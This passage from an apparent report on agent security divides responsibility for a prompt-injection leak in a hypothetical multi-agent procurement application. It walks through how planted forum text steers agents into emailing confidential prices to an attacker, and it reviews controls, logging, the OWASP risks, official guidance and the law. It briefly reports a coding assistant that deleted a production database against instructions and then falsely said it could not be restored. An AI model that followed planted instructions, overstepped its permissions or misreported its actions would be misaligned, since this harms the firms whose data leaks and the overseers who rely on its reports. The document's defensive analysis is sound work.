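The search engine behind the connector can change even if the connector is pinned. The developer can run the same queries through the existing search provider and look for large differences, but the results will often differ for ordinary reasons. The search company will also see every query the Searcher sends, so the connector belongs in the first phase of the two-phase design, before any agent has opened a contract.

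## Who is responsible for what

The party responsible for a failure can be the one who could have prevented it, the one who ought to have prevented it, or the one who is legally liable for it. In the valve application, these may be different parties. The firm's mail administrator could stop every leak by email by blocking all messages to outside addresses, but nobody would expect that, because the staff write to suppliers all day. If the firm promised to keep Berrick's prices secret, Berrick may have a claim against the firm even when the fault was in software the firm had bought.

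Corrin is to blame for any attack it carries out. The others still have to divide the work of prevention among themselves.

### What each party controls

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several large model companies, describes agent security as a shared responsibility in its June 2026 brief. It argues that security guidance should fit the layers each party directly controls.

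The brief uses "developer" for different parties. It first describes developers as those who build the agent or its underlying system, but its list of roles makes them responsible for the underlying models. The software company that built the valve application is a developer only in the first sense. The list assigns some of the company's work, such as sandboxing and least privilege, to deployers, and other parts to the providers of "harnesses", the software that manages a model's memory, tools and steps. A company that reads only the list could conclude that most of its duties belong to somebody else.

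| Party | In the valve application | What it controls | Closest term in the brief's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company that trained the model | How often the model follows planted text | Developer |
| Application developer | The software company | The agents, their tools and what passes between them | Harness provider, and partly deployer |
| Tool supplier | The search company | The connector's code and the search results | Tooling provider or third party |
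| Deployer | The manufacturing firm | Which accounts and documents the application can reach | Deployer |
| User | The analyst | The request and any approvals | User |

### The case for the application developer

The argument for giving the application developer the main duty has three premises:

1. The harm that planted text can do depends mostly on the combination of data, tools and autonomy around the model.
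2. Only the application developer chooses that combination.
3. A party that alone chooses a dangerous combination ought to make it safe or not sell it.

The evidence for the first premise is good. Puppala and colleagues found that the same model had very different break rates in different designs. The Frontier Model Forum similarly notes that an injection with little effect in a tightly sandboxed agent could cause data theft in one with broad access to files and stored credentials.

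Only model providers can train a model to resist planted text, so that duty is theirs. Their work makes a large difference, as the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran showed. But the provider's duty doesn't replace the developer's, because no model resisted every attack, and a provider with thousands of customers doesn't know which of them have connected a Sender to a contract store. Providers should also give developers honest results from injection tests, including attack success rates for the model without extra safeguards, because developers can't choose a model well without them.

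Deployers pose a greater problem for the argument, because they often set permissions themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five allied agencies, describes a case close to the valve example. An organisation chooses a dangerous combination of permissions, giving a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews them only when it deploys the agent. An attacker who compromises a minor tool inherits all that access and can change contracts and approve payments.

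The second premise is too strong. The developer decides which combinations are possible, and the deployer chooses among them. If the valve application works only with full access to the analyst's mailbox, the firm can't grant it less. The agencies address their advice on deployment mainly to vendors and operators, but suggest that developers also read it to make sure their applications can support it. The developer's duty is therefore to offer a safe configuration and make it the default. A firm that knowingly switches it off takes on much of the responsibility for the consequences.

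Small developers lack means, which complicates the third premise. A company of three people can't hire hundreds of attackers to test its product or staff an incident team all night. But some of the most effective protections take little work. Restricting the Sender to a fixed recipient takes a few lines of code, and leaving out a tool takes none. The main drawback is a less capable product. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains OWASP's principle of "least agency" as giving agents only the autonomy that safe, bounded tasks require. A small developer can follow this principle by selling an application that does less. It may be excused for testing less because it lacks money, but not for selling an application with more autonomy than it can test.

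Once the second premise is corrected, the argument supports giving the main duty to the application developer and smaller duties to the other parties, who can't pass those duties on to the developer.

### Duties over the product's life

Before building the application, the developer should write a threat model that lists what needs protecting, who might attack it, by what route, and which control should stop them. One line for the valve application could list a forum post's route through the Reader and the Planner to the Sender, Berrick's price as the asset, the recipient check as the control, and the employee responsible for that check. The developer has to revise the threat model whenever the application changes, such as when it gains a new search connector.

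The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis for this work, because many failures come from interactions between components that each work correctly. The method starts with a loss, such as a leaked price, and identifies when an ordinary action would cause it. For example, sending the report is unsafe when the recipient was taken from a web page instead of chosen by the analyst.

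Secure defaults protect customers who never open the settings. The agencies recommend that an agent stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain, and that the designer or operator, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. They also warn against checking permissions only when the system starts. For example, if the analyst loses access to the contracts at noon, a run that began at eleven should lose it too.

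Adversarial tests need to cover the whole application, because Naik and colleagues' results for single agents didn't predict how a group would behave. For the valve application, testers could plant text in a copy of the forum thread, a contract and a tool description. A run would fail if the report reached the wrong person, a price appeared in a search query or the attacker's product came first. Testers should repeat the tests after any change of model, tool or prompt.

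If *n* independent runs produce no failures, the true failure rate for the kinds of attack tested could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, or one in 100 after 300 runs.

When something goes wrong, the developer or the firm must be able to revoke access quickly. The Sender needs its own credential so an administrator can cancel it without shutting down everything else. The same command should stop any running sub-agents, since they may have inherited the planted instruction, and isolate any memory they wrote.

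Incident response follows the sequence in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published by the American standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA. The
document was written for a different audience, organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Staff preserve the evidence, stop the activity, check that the containment works before they let the agents resume, and inform the affected parties, the government and the public.

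In the valve case, the affected parties include Berrick, which is neither a customer nor a user of the application. The developer should also warn its other customers, because the same page may have reached their agents. Once a fix is available, it should publish the flaw without working attack text. In an opinion article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the agencies' practices leave victims dangerously exposed.

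### What one useful log entry contains

A log should let an investigator connect each action to an agent and a user's request. This entry records the Sender's attempt to email the fake "verification desk":

```json
{ "time": "2026-12-07 10:42:18 UTC",
  "run": "R-5521", "step": 37,
  "user": "analyst-14",
  "request": "Email me the report.",
  "agent": "Sender", "called_by": "Planner, step 36",
  "software": "model build 12, prompt 8, email tool 2.4",
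  "tool": "send_email",
  "arguments": { "to": "verification desk",
                 "attachment": "report, hash 7c1e" },
  "origins": { "to": "forum post, fetched at step 12",
               "attachment": "Writer, step 35" },
  "credential": "mail token 88, send only",
  "decision": "blocked: recipient is not the analyst",
  "result": "no message sent" }
```

Without the `request` and `called_by` fields, the entry would show that the Sender tried to send an email but not why. The `origins` field lets the developer search for every other run that fetched the same forum post. The software versions matter because the same brief may produce a different action after an update. The hash identifies the exact report without copying Berrick's prices into the log, which many more people may be able to read.

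Sotiropoulos (2026), a co-lead of OWASP's work on agents, recommends logging everything with provenance in the slide deck *Agentic Security*. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that complete logs grow very large and contain much repetition. They also point out that tools may act outside the part of the system the operator monitors, as the postmark-mcp backdoor did. A copy of the mail server's log would have shown the extra recipient.

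The agencies recommend that agents be unable to write to logs directly and that a person review any request to delete logs. The application should therefore record the actual tool call instead of relying on the agent's description of it. Somebody also has to check the log soon after a run, since OpenAI found the Medicare breach only weeks later.

### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 as a starting point for developers and security teams. The names below come from the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025).

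| Risk | What it could look like in the valve application |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | The forum thread gives the Planner the extra task of contacting the "verification desk" |
| Tool misuse | The Sender uses its permitted email tool to send the report to Corrin |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The Archivist opens a contract for an employee who may not see it |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An email package copies every report to a stranger |
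| Unexpected code execution | A charting tool for the Writer runs a program from a web page |
| Memory and context poisoning | The Planner saves the false requirement and follows it next month |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Somebody forges a message from the Planner to the Sender |
| Cascading failures | One wrong summary affects every later search |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | The analyst approves an address because the application calls it verified |
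| Rogue agents | The Reader breaks into a site that has refused access |

The categories overlap. OWASP maps prompt injection to six of the ten, according to Help Net Security, and the "verification desk" alone fits at least three. The list is useful as a set of reminders, but counting incidents in each category would mean little. The list also has no clear place for one problem in the valve example, where an agent reveals a secret through an ordinary search without being manipulated.

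Sotiropoulos and colleagues insist that these risks aren't theoretical, but their post names a real incident for only six of them. It names none for privilege abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or misplaced human trust. That is no reason to drop these four from a threat model, because research supports some of them. The OMNI-LEAK experiments, for example, provide evidence for the risk of privilege abuse.

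### Where official guidance agrees and differs

CISA (2026) announced the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate on 1 May. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies in the United States, Canada and New Zealand co-wrote it, so it also represents their positions. These agencies and OWASP agree on least privilege, isolation, approval for consequential actions, detailed logs and regular red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Their agreement isn't fully independent, because a NIST researcher was one of OWASP's reviewers and the agencies recommend OWASP's lists for threat modelling.

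The sources differ most over how much an agent should do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The valve application reads confidential prices, so someone following this advice strictly would leave out the Archivist. The Frontier Model Forum instead asks deployers to weigh security against usability.

NIST's work on agents is spread over several projects. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* proposes sets of security controls for particular uses, including single-agent and multi-agent systems. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* explains that the agency renamed the project in October 2026 because an executive order requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". On 9 November, NIST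 (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and possible mitigations, which is open for comment until 18 December.

NIST's centre for AI standards (formerly CAISI, now CAISSI) has an initiative on agent standards and has asked for public input on securing agents. The law firm Pillsbury thinks the initiative could lead to guidance that affects procurement and supplier checks.

CAISSI also helped write the October practices on incidents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls them the first government effort of this kind, although the joint guidance on agents had appeared five months earlier. The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. The article explains that an action resulting from prompt injection counts as instructed because an attacker directed it.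 The definition would therefore seem to cover the Medicare breach but not an email to the "verification desk".

OWASP instead argues that one team should handle both attacks and accidental failures, as Help Net Security reports. In 2025, a coding assistant at the software company Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing, then falsely reported that nobody could restore it. No attacker was involved, but OWASP argues that one could have exploited the same permissions. Having one team suits an application developer better because, in the first hour after a leak, nobody may know whether planted text was involved, and the staff have to cancel the same credentials either way.

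Some of the advice doesn't fit the experimental evidence well. Sotiropoulos recommends approval for each action, but people who see many prompts tend to approve nearly all of them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that several agents should agree before a moderately risky action, but their agreement adds little if they have all read the same forum thread. A fixed policy check, as in Safin and colleagues' pipeline, doesn't have this weakness.

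The guidance is vaguest about how to divide responsibility. The agencies tell organisations to assign responsibility for errors and define legal accountability, but they don't say how developers and deployers should share them. They also don't set an acceptable attack success rate or a minimum number of tests, so two companies could both claim to follow the guidance after doing very different amounts of work.

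### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, imposes duties mainly according to what a system is for. Comparing valve suppliers isn't one of the high-risk uses in its Annex III, which include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. If the developer sold the same six agents for recruitment, Article 15 would require the system to resist outsiders who try to exploit its weaknesses, and Article 12 would require it to record logs automatically. Deployers would have to keep any logs they control for at least six months. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

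Two other parts of the Act may matter sooner. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required providers of general-purpose models to inform companies that build on them about the models' capabilities and limits, with an exception for some open-source models. Article 50 requires that people dealing directly with an AI system be told that they are, unless it is obvious. Article 50 would apply if the developer let the Sender correspond with Berrick's sales office on its own.

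The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers software products sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. It would cover the valve application if the firm installs it, but generally not if the firm only uses it through a website. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that somebody is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. A missing recipient check seems to count as a vulnerability, but it is less clear whether a model's general tendency to follow planted text does. The Act's main duties, including secure defaults, care in choosing outside components and security updates, apply from 11 December 2027.

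Other deadlines depend on the industry. Help Net Security lists four hours for major incidents under DORA, the EU's law for the financial sector, and 24 hours for an early warning under NIS2, which covers many important industries and may apply to the manufacturing firm. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline, starting in 2027, and California's SB 53 sets one of 15 days. Both state laws cover developers of the most advanced models, so they wouldn't apply to the valve application's developer.

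American law has few rules written specifically for agents. Under section 7001(h) of title 15 of the US Code, a contract isn't invalid just because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person being bound. The section doesn't define when an action is attributable. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation or point to another party's fault.

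In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against a maker of screening software as the employers' agent, in the legal sense. The ruling didn't find the company liable, but it suggests that a software supplier can't always leave legal responsibility to its customers.

### Apportioning one leak

Suppose the attack with the "verification desk" succeeds, and Corrin receives the report with Berrick's price of 41 euros. The developer had let the Sender write to any address by default. It had also built a setting, described in the manual, that restricted recipients to the firm's own staff, but the firm's administrator never turned it on. The application did not prompt the analyst.

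| Party | Could it have prevented the leak? | Ought it to have? | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application developer | Yes, with a safe default | Yes, and it bears the main share | Depends largely on its contract with the firm |
| Manufacturing firm | Yes, with the setting | Yes, but it bears a smaller share | Berrick may claim first against the firm if it promised confidentiality |
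| Model provider | It could only make the leak less likely | It bears little if it published honest injection results | Depends on its terms with the developer |
| Search company | Not realistically | No, since it returned a genuine forum page | Little exposure |
| Analyst | No, since she saw no prompt | No | Little exposure |

The firm may therefore have to pay Berrick first and then try to recover the money from the developer. If their contract limits the developer's liability, the firm could bear most of the loss even though the developer had the greater duty. Both could also pursue Corrin if they can prove who controlled the address.

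Different facts would change how responsibility is divided. If the developer had restricted recipients by default and the firm had removed the restriction to save time, the firm would be mainly responsible. If the analyst had approved a prompt stating that the address came from a forum and that the report contained Berrick's prices, she and her employer would be partly responsible. If the email package had secretly added the recipient, its supplier would be to blame, though the developer would have to show that it had checked the package and pinned its version.

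To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs a record of where the recipient's address came from. A developer without this record would struggle to show that someone else made the mistake.
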